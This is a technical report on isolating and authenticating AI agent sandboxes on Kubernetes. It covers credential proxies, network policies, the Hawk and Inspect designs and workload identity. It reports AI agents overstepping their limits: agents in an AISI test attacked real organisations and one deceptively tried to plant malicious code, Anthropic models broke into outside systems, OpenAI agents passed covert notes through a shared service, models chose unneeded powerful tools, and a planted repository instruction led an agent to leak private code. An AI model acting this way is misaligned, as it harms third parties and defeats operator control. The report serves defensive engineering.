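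In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design in their own company's product. Code in the sandbox names a connector, such as GitHub's, and a vault outside adds the credential, but only to requests for that connector's configured address. The researchers ran 16 probes from inside the sandbox, and all had the expected security outcome. A request to GitHub succeeded, and the probes found no credential in the sandbox's environment variables or in the usual file locations. The credential also did not reach three services that send back whatever they receive.

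The successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no network access would have passed most of the other probes. The tests did not cover redirects or a compromised destination. One connector also failed because the vault put the key in a header that the provider did not read. That failure exposed nothing, but it shows that a proxy has to send credentials in the form each service accepts.

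This is decent evidence that a proxy can stop code from reading a secret, but the proxy doesn't stop the code from misusing the access. Kenney and colleagues rated each threat by likelihood and impact, with a maximum score of 25. In their judgement, the vault cut the risk of code finding a credential from 20 to 4. It cut the risk from a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15, because the vault doesn't change what a token permits.

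Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a GitHub coding assistant with a broad, older type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A proxy that attached the same token to every GitHub request would have let the attack through. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented it.

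A proxy is still safer than giving the agent the key. An attacker can use a stolen key from anywhere until someone revokes it, but can use the proxy only while they control the agent. The proxy also applies its limits to every request, and the operator can replace the key without changing the agent.

The limits have to cover operations as well as destinations, because some services issue new credentials on request. For example, an account with permission to create service account tokens can request one from the API server. If a proxy forwarded that request for an agent, the agent would receive a credential of its own in the response.

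For an executor that runs untrusted code, the proxy is safer in a separate pod than in a sidecar. Containers in one pod share a gVisor kernel or a Kata virtual machine, so an attacker who took over that kernel could read the keys in Maiti's sidecar without reaching the node. Podala Narasimha keeps credentials in tool servers, which run in separate pods, so the same attacker would have another boundary to cross. A sidecar does protect the keys from a script that only searches files and environment variables.

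### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow permissions cause some legitimate tasks to fail. After summarising the issues, Parkinson and colleagues' coding assistant might have to repair a failing build, which requires permission to change code. The operator can grant that permission in advance, but then the agent can also use it to follow a planted instruction. Alternatively, the agent can ask a person each time.

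Asking users to approve an agent's actions works badly if they approve almost everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't show how users treat harmful ones, but it suggests that most prompts interrupted people without changing what happened.

Leaving the choice to the model does not work well either. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Parkinson et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 544 tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Reviewers discarded any task that the ordinary tools could not complete, so a model never needed a powerful tool. Even so, six of the eleven models chose one in more than 30% of cases.

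A later experiment, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), gave eight models the same tasks and added each tool's privilege level to its description. This reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. In the best configuration, which also told the model to use the least privilege, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. In nearly half of the tasks, the model still failed or used a powerful tool it didn't need, so the operator still has to withhold unneeded tools.

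Parkinson and colleagues propose permissions that expand and contract. An agent starts with a small baseline and can gain more permissions temporarily, up to a maximum that its owner sets. Each added permission uses part of a budget that refills over time. The amount used depends partly on how powerful the permission is. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The amount also rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as the three properties in the Rule of Two. If the session has a share *φ* of those properties, the amount is multiplied by 1/(1 − *φ*), which is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two, and the system refuses any permission that would add the third.

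A session keeps its properties after a loan expires, because the model has already read the data. This rule is a sensible way to handle agents that gather dangerous powers one at a time. A model has no natural reason to save its budget, though, so a separate component has to enforce the limits. Nobody has tested the scheme yet, and an attacker might deliberately exhaust the budget to stop an agent from working.

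Permissions that are too narrow cause errors that someone then fixes, but permissions that are too broad cause none, so an exception that an operator makes for one task can stay in place for years. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed.

To limit this drift, operators can set a new admission policy's binding to warn or audit before it blocks anything, and see which legitimate requests it would have rejected. They can also test their policies automatically, as Agent Sandbox does by submitting 17 forbidden configurations to a real API server and checking that it rejects each one. According to Kubernetes, version 0.4.5 of Agent Sandbox added sample policies that stop people from using sandboxes to gain RBAC permissions. Operators should also regularly review access and remove old bindings as well as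 unused roles, because Kubernetes warns that a new user with the same name as a deleted one inherits the old user's rights.

A drop in attacks is not enough to show that such measures work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluations should also measure how often a system wrongly refuses legitimate requests, how much delay it adds and how much it burdens users.

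Software can partly automate the task of restricting Linux capabilities. *KubeCap* (2026) found that 74.67% of the Kubernetes projects it examined did not configure capabilities, and only 19.33% dropped them all. Its tool analyses a program's code to identify the capabilities it needs, and removed an average of 54.97% of capabilities across ten projects. This method suits calling programs and tool servers because their code exists before deployment. An executor that only does calculations can drop every capability without analysis.

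## Network limits: what a sandbox can reach

Omitting the service account token from an executor removes its Kubernetes credential, but a script running there can still try to connect to a database, another customer's executor or any website. Network isolation limits which machines and services a program can exchange data with, whereas kernel isolation limits what it can do to the machine it runs on.

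An operator sets a sandbox's network limits separately from its isolation from the host, so a sandbox can have one without the other. In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents in virtual machines, which are strongly isolated from their host, but gave them open internet access. Sandboxes on Hawk, a platform that the evaluation organisation METR uses to test AI models, can have the opposite combination. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a Hawk sandbox can reach almost nothing by default, but at the standard setting it may share the node's kernel like any ordinary container.

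### How a NetworkPolicy works

A NetworkPolicy is a Kubernetes object that lists the connections that pods with certain labels may make (egress) or accept (ingress). Its rules allow traffic to or from other pods, namespaces or ranges of IP addresses, and can limit that traffic to certain ports, the numbers that distinguish the services at one address.

When an executor tries to open a connection, the rules in Kubernetes' *Network Policies* work like this:

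1. If no egress policy selects the executor, it may connect to anything.
2. If one or more egress policies select it, it may make only the connections that at least one of them allows.
3. If the destination is also a pod, the same test applies to that pod's ingress policies, and both ends have to allow the connection.
4. Replies on an allowed connection pass automatically.

The first rule is why the wrong label in Google's tutorial matters: unless another policy selects the executors, they can connect anywhere.

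A default-deny policy has an empty selector, so it applies to every pod in the namespace, however the pods are labelled. It allows no connections. The operator then adds policies for the connections that particular pods need. As with RBAC, policies can only add permissions, so a policy that allows all egress cancels the default-deny for the pods it selects. Denying all egress also blocks DNS, the service that translates names such as github.com into IP addresses, so most agents need an exception for it.

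Kubernetes relies on the network plugin, the software that connects the pods, to enforce these policies, and not every plugin does. On a cluster without enforcement, the API server still accepts the policy and the operator can see it in the list, but traffic flows as before. Agent Sandbox's *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS*, a guide for Microsoft's Kubernetes service, warns that such clusters "silently ignore" the policy. Operators can check enforcement by trying a connection that the policy should block. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* recommends trying both a name and a fixed IP address from inside the sandbox, and not accepting one failed request as proof.

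A plugin that enforces policies still leaves some gaps:

- If a pod starts before the plugin has processed a new policy, the pod may run unprotected until it has.
- Most plugins ignore policies for pods that share the node's network, which is a good reason for Agent Sandbox's admission policy to forbid such pods.
- A pod can always exchange traffic with its own node.
- When an operator tightens a policy, the plugin may leave existing connections open. Podala Narasimha includes a quarantine policy in his procedure for stopping a rogue agent, but he also revokes the agent's identity and scales it to zero, which ends its connections along with its pods.

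Small mistakes in the file can also change what the policy allows. Suppose an operator wants to admit only the pods labelled `router` in the proxy namespace. The label and the namespace belong in a single entry. One extra dash splits them into two entries, and the policy then admits every pod in the proxy namespace, plus every pod labelled `router` in the sandbox's own namespace.

### Rules based on domain names

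An agent that downloads code needs to reach github.com, whatever its current IP address. Cloud services change their addresses and often use many at once, so Podala Narasimha considers rules based on IP addresses insufficient for them. If the operator lists exact addresses, the agent loses access when they change, while allowing a wide range may let the agent reach other companies' machines.

A standard NetworkPolicy cannot match domain names, but some network plugins have their own type of policy that can. With Cilium, a widely used plugin, it works like this:

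1. The sandbox asks for the address of github.com, and the request passes through Cilium's DNS proxy.
2. The proxy reads the addresses in the answer, and Cilium links them to the allowed name.
3. The sandbox connects to one of these addresses on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and Cilium lets the connection through.
4. If the sandbox tries an address that no rule allows, Cilium drops the connection.

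Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates this with two sandboxes, one for team A and one for team B. Both may make DNS lookups, but at first only team A's policy allows github.com. Team A's sandbox can copy a repository from GitHub. Team B's sandbox can look up the address, but its connection times out. After the operator adds a policy for team B, the same command works there, which rules out a broken network as the cause of the earlier failure.

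Cilium identifies pods by their labels, so anyone who can change a pod's labels can change which network rules apply to it. Each sandbox in the demonstration also has its own service account, but Cilium doesn't use these accounts, and according to the guide, deleting both would change nothing.

Domain rules also have weaknesses. Many websites can share one IP address, so a rule that allows one site may open others at the same address. In one of Hawk's configurations, Cilium reduces this problem by also checking the name the sandbox gives when it starts an encrypted connection. DNS lookups can leak information too, because the name in a query travels to outside servers even if the plugin blocks the connection that follows. Podala Narasimha's sample policy lets agents look up any name, but restricting lookups to the allowed names would be safer.

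Google and Microsoft offer network rules based on domain names in their Kubernetes services. Podala Narasimha reports that Google's version handles at most 50 IP addresses per domain name. Microsoft's version is a paid add-on that relies on Cilium. It may slow down above about 1,000 requests a second per pod, far more than most executors would make. AWS's *Agent Sandbox on EKS* adds Cilium to support domain rules on Amazon's service.

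Cilium can also record what it blocks, which a standard NetworkPolicy cannot do. In the demonstration, the operator can see that team B's sandbox tried to reach github.com, and can set an alert for such attempts. An executor that should only draw charts has no reason to contact an unfamiliar domain, so even one blocked attempt is worth investigating.

### Targets inside the cluster

A script with no internet access could still attack systems inside the cluster. One target is the node's metadata service, whose address on the major clouds is 169.254.169.254. Amazon's Kubernetes service has a second address, 169.254.170.23, that supplies pods with cloud credentials. An operator might give an agent internet access with a rule that allows every IP address. That rule includes both of these addresses, so the operator has to list them as exceptions, along with the cluster's internal ranges.

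The cluster's DNS server translates the names of internal services into addresses, so a script can find services by guessing their names. Blocking internal DNS makes them harder to find, but a script that already knows an address can connect without a lookup. The operator therefore also has to block the connections themselves.

A network policy can also stop one sandbox from connecting to another. In Agent Sandbox's guide for Microsoft's service, Alice and Bob each have an agent in a separate pod in the same namespace. The policy lets these pods accept connections only from a router, which passes on the users' requests. Alice's pod therefore can't connect to Bob's, even if its own egress rules would allow it.

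The guide's egress rules are looser than its description of them. They allow DNS traffic and connections on port 443 without specifying a destination, which in a NetworkPolicy means any destination. As printed, they appear to let agents reach the API server, which commonly uses port 443, and the many internal services that also use it, although the guide states that agents cannot reach either. The guide also states that agents cannot reach the metadata service, which is probably true because that service normally uses port 80. The rules also allow every encrypted website, although the agents need only one model provider. An operator who copies this policy should narrow it to that provider with a domain rule.

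Even a perfect block on traffic between sandboxes stops only direct connections. OpenAI's agents communicated by leaving notes in a package service they could all reach.

### Three published designs

The Agent Sandbox project, AISI and METR have each published software that applies these controls to agents. Their software differs mainly in who decides what a sandbox may reach.

In Agent Sandbox, whoever writes the template decides what its sandboxes can reach. All sandboxes from a template share one NetworkPolicy, so if one agent needs an extra destination, either it gets its own template or all the other sandboxes get that access too.

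The destinations that Kubernetes lists as blocked by the default policy are all internal, so a sandbox whose template has no policy may still reach the public internet. Podala Narasimha describes networking in Google's managed version as "default-deny", which a reader could easily take to mean that sandboxes have no internet access. An operator who needs to block internet access should set an explicit policy and test it.

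Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox CRDs* notes that the template's policy field follows the standard NetworkPolicy format, so it can't contain domain names. To use Cilium's rules instead, the operator can set the template to `Unmanaged` and write the policies separately. The controller then creates no policy, so an operator who forgets to write one may leave the sandboxes unrestricted.

AISI's Kubernetes plugin for Inspect, its evaluation program, sets network rules in each test's configuration file. The setting `allowDomains` lists permitted domains, `allowCIDR` lists ranges of IP addresses, and `allowEntities` lists broader groups, such as everything outside the cluster. This suits a laboratory, where every test may need a different small network, such as access to a single website or to none. But whoever writes a test also sets its limits, so a laboratory that borrows a test may get open internet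 access along with it. *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* says that the plugin reflects AISI's own infrastructure and that other organisations may have to adapt it.

A METR staff member told AISI that METR built Hawk on top of Inspect. Hawk uses the plugin's settings and adds protections that no test can turn off. Sandboxes cannot reach METR's private cloud network or either of Amazon's metadata addresses, and the pods of one sample (a single run of a test) cannot reach those of another. METR warns that this last protection applies only to connections leaving a sandbox. The samples' shared namespace is not itself a boundary, so another program in the cluster might still be able to connect to their pods.

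Hawk also has two levels that determine how internet access is granted. At `standard`, the test's own file sets it, as in Inspect. At `strict`, only the person who starts the evaluation can grant it, so a borrowed test cannot give itself access. Hawk will not run a test that requests internet access if that person has not granted any.

| | Agent Sandbox | Inspect's plugin | Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
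| Who sets the limits | The template's author | The test's author | The test's author at `standard`, whoever starts the evaluation at `strict` |
| What one set of rules covers | Every sandbox from the template | One test | One test or a set of tests |
| How rules identify outside services | IP ranges and ports | Domains, IP ranges and broad groups | The same at `standard`, mostly exact host names at `strict` |
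| Blocks that a test cannot remove | Not applicable | Depends on the laboratory's cluster | Private cloud network, metadata service and other samples |

Hawk rejects some configurations that it can't carry out faithfully. Internet access normally applies to a whole sandbox, which may contain several services. Hawk won't run a file that specifies internet access for one service and an internal network for another, because the second service would end up online without the file's author knowing. An author who wants to hide something from the agent, such as the answers to a test, can put it in a service with no network access. Hawk can still reach that service through the Kubernetes API to score the test.

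On many deployments, a `strict` sandbox reaches the internet through a proxy that restricts its requests. For hosts on the ordinary list, the proxy accepts only requests that normally retrieve data, with at most one byte of content. It makes an exception for three code-hosting sites so that an agent can copy repositories from them but not send changes back. The proxy also refuses to connect to any name that resolves to a private address, since an allowed name could otherwise lead back into the cluster.

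These limits break some legitimate software. Programs that ignore proxy settings, including some Java programs, can't reach any of the named hosts. Browsers can't open encrypted pages through the proxy because they keep their own list of trusted certificates. Researchers can list these exceptions and test for them in advance, so the limits seem reasonable for tests of hacking ability. They would be harder to accept for a general web research agent, which can't name its destinations before it starts.

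### The AISI incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring hacking ability. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

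Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

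The agents ran in virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems. None escaped, and AISI reports that none tried to. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. Willison (2026) wrote that the lack of any network sandboxing was what surprised him most about the incident. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

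On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. Such monitoring might have caught the problem sooner.

A list of allowed domains might not have prevented the worst of it. Much of the activity took place on GitHub, an obvious site to allow if an agent has to download tools. The Cilium policy in Agent Sandbox's demonstration doesn't distinguish between reading and posting on github.com, so it would have allowed both. Hawk's proxy would have refused most requests that post content there. For sites like GitHub, where anyone can publish, limiting the type of request may matter more than the list of allowed domains.

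AISI has since begun building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, and says it already used such controls in all its other evaluations. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

Nobody had told these agents to leave real people alone, but that instruction only helps if the model recognises that its target is real. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. A network rule would have blocked the connection either way.

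### When the internet is open by mistake

Anthropic had a similar problem for a different reason. The Record reports that Anthropic's models compromised three real organisations during tests in which someone had accidentally left internet access open. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

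AISI's network was doing what staff had intended, so AISI could have prevented its incident by reconsidering that decision. At Anthropic, the decision was sound but the configuration didn't match it, so finding the problem required checking what the sandbox could reach, not just reviewing the plan.

This second kind of failure happens easily in Kubernetes, because a policy with the wrong label and a policy on a cluster that doesn't enforce policies both look normal in the list of objects. METR advises researchers to read Hawk's final generated rules before a sensitive test, and acknowledges that Hawk does not yet test the isolation automatically. Reading the rules can catch a wrong setting, but only trying a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox can show whether the network plugin enforces them. This check takes seconds, and an operator could automate it to run before every evaluation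 and cancel the evaluation if the connection succeeds.

### What an allowed destination can receive

Network rules control where data can go, but not what happens to it there. METR acknowledges that none of its network settings stops a sandbox from sending data to an allowed host, for example by uploading it to a public index of software packages. Hawk's proxy blocks ordinary uploads, but a script can still hide data in the address or other details of a request to read a page.

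Allowing a host also allows every account on it. An operator may permit a cloud storage service so that an agent can read the company's files, but a hostile script with an attacker's credentials can then send those files to the attacker's account on the same service. For requests that need a login, Hawk's proxy can replace the sandbox's usual login header with one the operator has chosen. METR warns that a key in another part of the request still gets through. Podala Narasimha mentions a Google Cloud feature that limits where data can flow within Google's services, even for callers with valid credentials.

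The model provider is the hardest destination to block, because an agent that uses a hosted model can't work without it. Podala Narasimha lists this connection as a remaining risk in his design. Anything the agent reads may go to the provider, and its protection then depends on contracts and rules about where the provider may store it. An operator can reduce the risk by removing passwords and personal details from logs before the agent reads them.

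Only the calling program has to contact the provider, though. Hawk's sandbox has neither a key for the model nor the address of the model service, and Podala Narasimha's sandboxes usually have no outside access. SpreadsheetAnalyst's executor could work the same way, since the only thing it needs from the network is the calling program's script. But whatever the script prints still goes back to the calling program, which passes it to Google's model service.

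## Authentication: proving which workload is calling

A network policy can let SpreadsheetAnalyst's calling program reach its executor and keep other pods out, but it gives the executor no proof of who opened a particular connection. Authenticating a workload means checking evidence that a request comes from one particular program. It is easy to confuse with three related things:

- Network location is the address a request came from.
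- Encryption stops others from reading or changing a message on its way, whoever sent it.
- Authorisation decides whether a caller, once identified, may do what it asks.

A system can have one of these without the others. Switching the web page in Google's tutorial from HTTP to HTTPS would encrypt the traffic and prove to users which site they had reached, but without a login the agent couldn't identify them. Conversely, in some executors an operator can make sandboxd, the program that carries out the caller's commands, require a secret token. Agent Sandbox's *Python Client* warns that this token does not add TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, so the traffic still crosses the cluster as plain text. Anyone who can read that traffic can copy the token.

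### Why addresses and shared keys are weak evidence

When a pod goes away, Kubernetes can give its IP address to a new pod. Suppose the calling program remembers the address of Alice's executor, the pod fails, and Bob's new executor gets the same address. The program then sends its next script, with Alice's data in it, to Bob's executor. Agent Sandbox recommends using a DNS name when clients and sandboxes do not trust each other, because the name points to the current pod. The name helps the caller find the executor, but the executor can't use it to identify the caller.

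A shared API key still works after a restart, but it proves only that the caller has the key. If ten agents use one key for a log-search server, the server can't identify which of them ran a search. If one agent leaks the key, the operator has to replace it for all ten. Cloudflare describes storing keys in environment variables or secret files as arguably the simplest way to authenticate an agent and the least secure, since the operator has to trust that the sandbox will never leak them.

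### Service account tokens

A service account token is a signed statement of which account a pod runs under. Kubernetes (2026) describes it as the platform's main built-in identity for programs until now. Suppose SpreadsheetAnalyst's calling program has to identify itself to the sandbox router:

1. The pod's description asks for a token with the audience `sandbox-router`, which names the service that should accept it, and a lifetime of one hour.
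2. The kubelet on the pod's node requests the token. The API server refuses if the pod is running on a different node.
3. The API server signs a token that contains the account, the namespace, the audience, the expiry time, and the pod's name and UID. A UID is an identifier that Kubernetes never reuses.
4. The kubelet writes the token to a file before the program starts, and replaces it before it expires.
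5. The program sends the token along with each request, and the router checks it.

The router can make that check itself by verifying the signature with the cluster's public key and then reading the audience and expiry time. Cloud providers do this because they are outside the cluster. The router can also send the token to the API server in a request called a TokenReview, which also confirms that the pod and the account still exist. If someone deletes the pod at 10:05 and the token expires at 11:00, a stolen copy passes the router's own check for another 55 minutes, while a TokenReview rejects it soon after the deletion.

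These are bearer tokens, so whoever holds one can use it, and the program has to send the whole token to every service it calls. The token's audience limits the damage if one of those services is compromised. If SpreadsheetAnalyst sent the router its ordinary token, which is meant for the API server, a compromised router could use it to create pods. The API server would reject a token issued for `sandbox-router`, but the router could still present it to any other service that accepts that audience. The Kubernetes project acknowledges that limits on time, audience and pod are only partial defences.

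Podala Narasimha recommends short-lived tokens with a specific audience for any pod that needs a token. These are worth requesting explicitly because Kubernetes has by default extended the lifetime of automatically mounted tokens to as much as a year, so that old programs that never reread the token file keep working.

### SPIFFE certificates

A certificate lets a caller prove its identity without handing over the whole credential. The certificate is public and contains an identity and the signature of an authority that others trust. The caller keeps the matching private key and proves that it has the key by signing something with it.

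SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. Podala Narasimha suggests using both when identities have to work across several clusters and outside Kubernetes. In Alauda's *Security Architecture*, which documents a commercial Kubernetes platform, an identity has the form `spiffe://<trust-domain>/ns/<namespace>/sa/<service-account>`. The trust domain is the organisation or installation that issues the identity.

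SPIRE doesn't take a program's word for what it is. It collects facts from parts of the system that the program doesn't control, which is called attestation:

1. An operator registers a rule, for example that pods in the `analytics` namespace under the account `spreadsheet-analyst` get a certain SPIFFE identity.
2. On each node runs a SPIRE helper (confusingly also called an agent, though it contains no AI). On Kubernetes it usually sends the SPIRE server a service account token of its own. The server checks this token with the API server, learns which node the helper is on, and gives it a certificate.
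3. The calling program connects to the helper through a local socket. It needs no password.
4. The node's kernel identifies the process at the other end of the socket, and the kubelet identifies the pod that the process belongs to and the account it runs under.
5. If these facts match the rule, the helper creates a private key and has the server sign a certificate for it. The program receives both, plus a list of authorities to trust. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper renews it in time.

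The fourth step requires the process to be visible to the node's kernel. Code under Kata runs on a different kernel, and gVisor by default stops sandboxed programs from connecting to the node's sockets. SPIRE is therefore a better fit for calling programs and tool servers in ordinary containers than for executors, which rarely need their own identity.

### Mutual TLS

Ordinary HTTPS proves only the server's identity. In mutual TLS both ends prove theirs. If SpreadsheetAnalyst's calling program contacts a log-search server, the connection opens like this:

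1. The two ends agree on temporary encryption keys.
2. The server sends its certificate and signs a record of the exchange so far with its private key.
3. The calling program checks the signature, the expiry time and the issuing authority, and confirms that the identity is the one it expects for the log-search server.
4. The calling program sends its own certificate and signature, and the server makes the same checks.

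Each signature covers one exchange, so a server that receives it cannot reuse it elsewhere, as it could with a token. Both ends have to check the identity in the certificate as well as its validity. Every workload in the trust domain has a valid certificate, so a server that accepts any valid certificate has confirmed only that the caller is one of perhaps thousands of workloads.

An agent gateway complicates authentication because it ends the caller's connection and opens a second one to the tool server with its own certificate. The tool server can then verify only that the gateway called, and has to trust the gateway to identify the original caller. The WIMSE working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is drafting ways to sign individual requests so that proof of the original caller can pass through a proxy. The US standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In February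 2026 it published for comment a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, which lists SPIFFE among the standards that might apply.

### What a service mesh adds

A program has to load certificates, renew them and check the other side's, and developers may get this wrong or skip it. A service mesh moves the work into proxies that intercept a pod's traffic. Istio, a widely used mesh, offers two arrangements:

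| | A proxy in every pod (sidecar) | Ambient mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where mutual TLS takes place | In the pod, next to the program | In one shared proxy per node |
| Where the private keys are | In each pod | In the node's proxy |
| Rules about HTTP requests | The same proxy applies them | A separate, optional proxy applies them |
| Adding existing pods to the mesh | The operator restarts them | The operator labels the namespace |
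| What an attacker gains from a proxy | One pod's identity | The identities of the pods on that node |

Alauda uses ambient mode, so a thousand small executor pods don't need a thousand extra proxies. Ambient mode also keeps the keys outside the pod, where a script that takes over the sandbox's kernel can't read them. However, it gives attackers a more valuable target on every node.

A mesh can also weaken the protection gained by withholding tokens. The proxy attaches the pod's identity to whatever traffic leaves the pod, so a hostile script can make authenticated calls without holding a key. If executors have to be in the mesh, they need a service account that no other service trusts.

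By default, Istio also accepts unencrypted connections so that programs outside the mesh keep working. An operator who wants every caller authenticated has to select strict mode. gVisor has its own network stack, so the mesh may fail to intercept traffic from workloads running in it.

### Pod certificates in Kubernetes 1.37

Since August 2026, Kubernetes has had a stable built-in way to deliver certificates to pods. The design proposal, *KEP-4317* (2023), lists it as alpha in release 1.34, beta in 1.35 and stable in 1.37. When a pod needs a certificate, the kubelet generates a private key and creates a request that names the pod, its service account and its node. The API server checks that the pod exists and belongs on that node, and that the node's own kubelet made the request. An attacker who takes over one node can therefore get certificates only for the pods on it. After these checks,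 a separate program called the signer issues or refuses the certificate. If it is issued, the kubelet writes the key and certificate into the container and renews them.

The delivery mechanism became stable, but Kubernetes does not yet include a signer, so an operator has to install one. Tinycert, an example signer, issues SPIFFE-compatible certificates but is "not a full production solution". Its developer, who also wrote the announcement, expects Kubernetes to include a SPIFFE signer eventually. Certificates from any future built-in signer will last at most 24 hours, while those from other signers may last up to 91 days. Kubernetes also leaves mutual TLS between pods to service meshes and similar projects.

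Unlike SPIRE's usual set-up on Kubernetes, this design sends no bearer token that could be stolen in transit, provided the kubelet and the signer both use certificates to identify themselves to the API server. The private key is still a file in the pod, however, and according to Kubernetes an attacker can extract it from a compromised workload or node. Using a certificate instead of a token stops the services an agent calls from impersonating it, but doesn't protect the agent's identity from code running in the same container.

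The signer also adds a point of failure. A pod that requests a certificate can't start until the signer responds, so if the signer fails, a warm pool whose pods need certificates stops refilling.

### A sandbox that started before its user arrived

Warm pools cause a problem for all of these mechanisms. An executor in a pool gets its service account, pod name and UID when it starts, possibly an hour before Alice asks for it. Its token or certificate can prove that it is a sandbox from this pool, but not that it is working for Alice.

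Agent Sandbox's controller fills part of the gap by marking the pod with the claim's identity when a claim adopts a Sandbox. The project's *Overview* says that outside services can see both the claim's name and its UID. The UID is safer to rely on. In the discussion of a proposed change to the controller (noeljackson, 2026, in *extensions*), a reviewer asked what happens if a user deletes a claim and creates another with the same name. If Alice's claim and then Bob's are both called `analysis`, a service that identifies claims by name would treat Bob's executor as Alice's, even though the UIDs differ.

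A label is still only a label, and a service that depends on it has to know who could have written it. OpenShell, an open-source system for running agents in sandboxes, published a stricter design in 2026. It wanted the speed of a pool, where binding a waiting pod took about 0.1 seconds in its tests and a cold start about four. Its existing check looked for an ID on the Sandbox object that pooled Sandboxes don't have, so it would have rejected all of them. In the new design, the sandbox presents a service account token and OpenShell's gateway follows a chain:

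1. A TokenReview confirms the audience, the service account, and the name and UID of a pod that is running now.
2. Exactly one Sandbox controls that pod.
3. Exactly one claim controls that Sandbox, and the claim's UID matches the Sandbox's label.
4. The claim still exists and its status names the same Sandbox.
5. The gateway's own database has a record, made when the gateway created the claim, that links this claim to the sandbox ID written on the pod.

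The gateway issues its own token for that one sandbox only if all five links hold. The last link matters most, because the earlier ones rely on cluster objects, and users may be able to influence some of the metadata on those objects. An automated security review of Malani (2026), an earlier version of the proposal, found nothing exploitable yet but warned about reused pods, user-controlled metadata and outdated records. The later implementation addresses some of these concerns. According to OpenShell, its database rejects any attempt to link an existing claim to a different sandbox.

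OpenShell considered writing the identity onto the pod after the claim instead. The gateway would then have needed permission to modify pods, and a sandbox might have requested its token before the identity was written.

The chain looks sound, but it starts with a token inside the sandbox, and the admission policy that Kubernetes publishes for Agent Sandbox is meant to keep such tokens out. An operator who wants both the chain and the policy has to make an exception, ideally for a token that only the gateway accepts. SpreadsheetAnalyst can avoid the problem because its executor makes no calls of its own. The calling program can identify the user it is serving, so it can do all the authenticating.

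### Two agents with one service account

If SpreadsheetAnalyst and the agent that handles the checkout alert both run under an account called `agents`, they get the same SPIFFE identity in Alauda's scheme and the same RBAC permissions. The log-search server then can't use the account to admit only the checkout agent, however strong the cryptography. Alauda therefore tells users to give each agent its own service account, and Podala Narasimha does the same for agents and for each class of tool server.

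Pods that share a service account can sometimes be told apart, because a token bound to a pod also contains the pod's name and UID. OpenShell's gateway reads these fields and looks up which sandbox the pod belongs to, so many sandboxes can share one account. RBAC doesn't use these fields, and neither do services that only read the account name. Pod UIDs also change whenever Kubernetes replaces a pod, so someone has to keep the list of which pod belongs to which sandbox up to date.

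It is reasonable to give agents with different jobs different accounts and to let identical executors share one. For example, a thousand copies of the same Python sandbox can all use a single account with no permissions.

Separate accounts help only if the rules restrict who can use them. An attacker with the calling program's permission to create pods could start one under the checkout agent's account, and Kubernetes and SPIRE would both issue that pod genuine credentials.

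### The sandbox router

The router reads a sandbox's name from a request's headers and forwards the request to that sandbox. Sandboxes often accept connections only from the router, but anyone who can use the router can get past that restriction. If the router doesn't authenticate callers, any pod that can reach the router can send commands to any sandbox whose name it has.

The release candidate for Agent Sandbox 0.5.0 addressed what Kubernetes called "vulnerabilities related to unauthenticated internal proxying". It tightened the network policy and made the router validate sandbox names strictly, so that a malformed name can't redirect a request. It also added optional bearer token authentication to the router. Unless an operator turned this on, the router still accepted anonymous callers after the upgrade.

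The same choice came up in *feat* (mastersingh24, 2026), which proposes a rewrite of the router in another programming language. The new router can check tokens by TokenReview or require mutual TLS, but by default it accepts all callers so that existing clients keep working. A reviewer found that the rewrite had dropped two of the old router's checks. One of them stopped callers from making the router connect to an internal address, such as that of the node's metadata service. The reviewer noted that, with authentication off by default, nothing else prevented this.

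With TokenReview turned on, the router in this version checks who is calling but not whether the caller owns the sandbox it names. If Bob's program presents a valid token and names Alice's sandbox, the router forwards the request. mastersingh24 listed an ownership check as still to do because the project had not agreed how to record who owns each sandbox. The router also caches each TokenReview result for 30 seconds by default, so it may accept a revoked token for that long.

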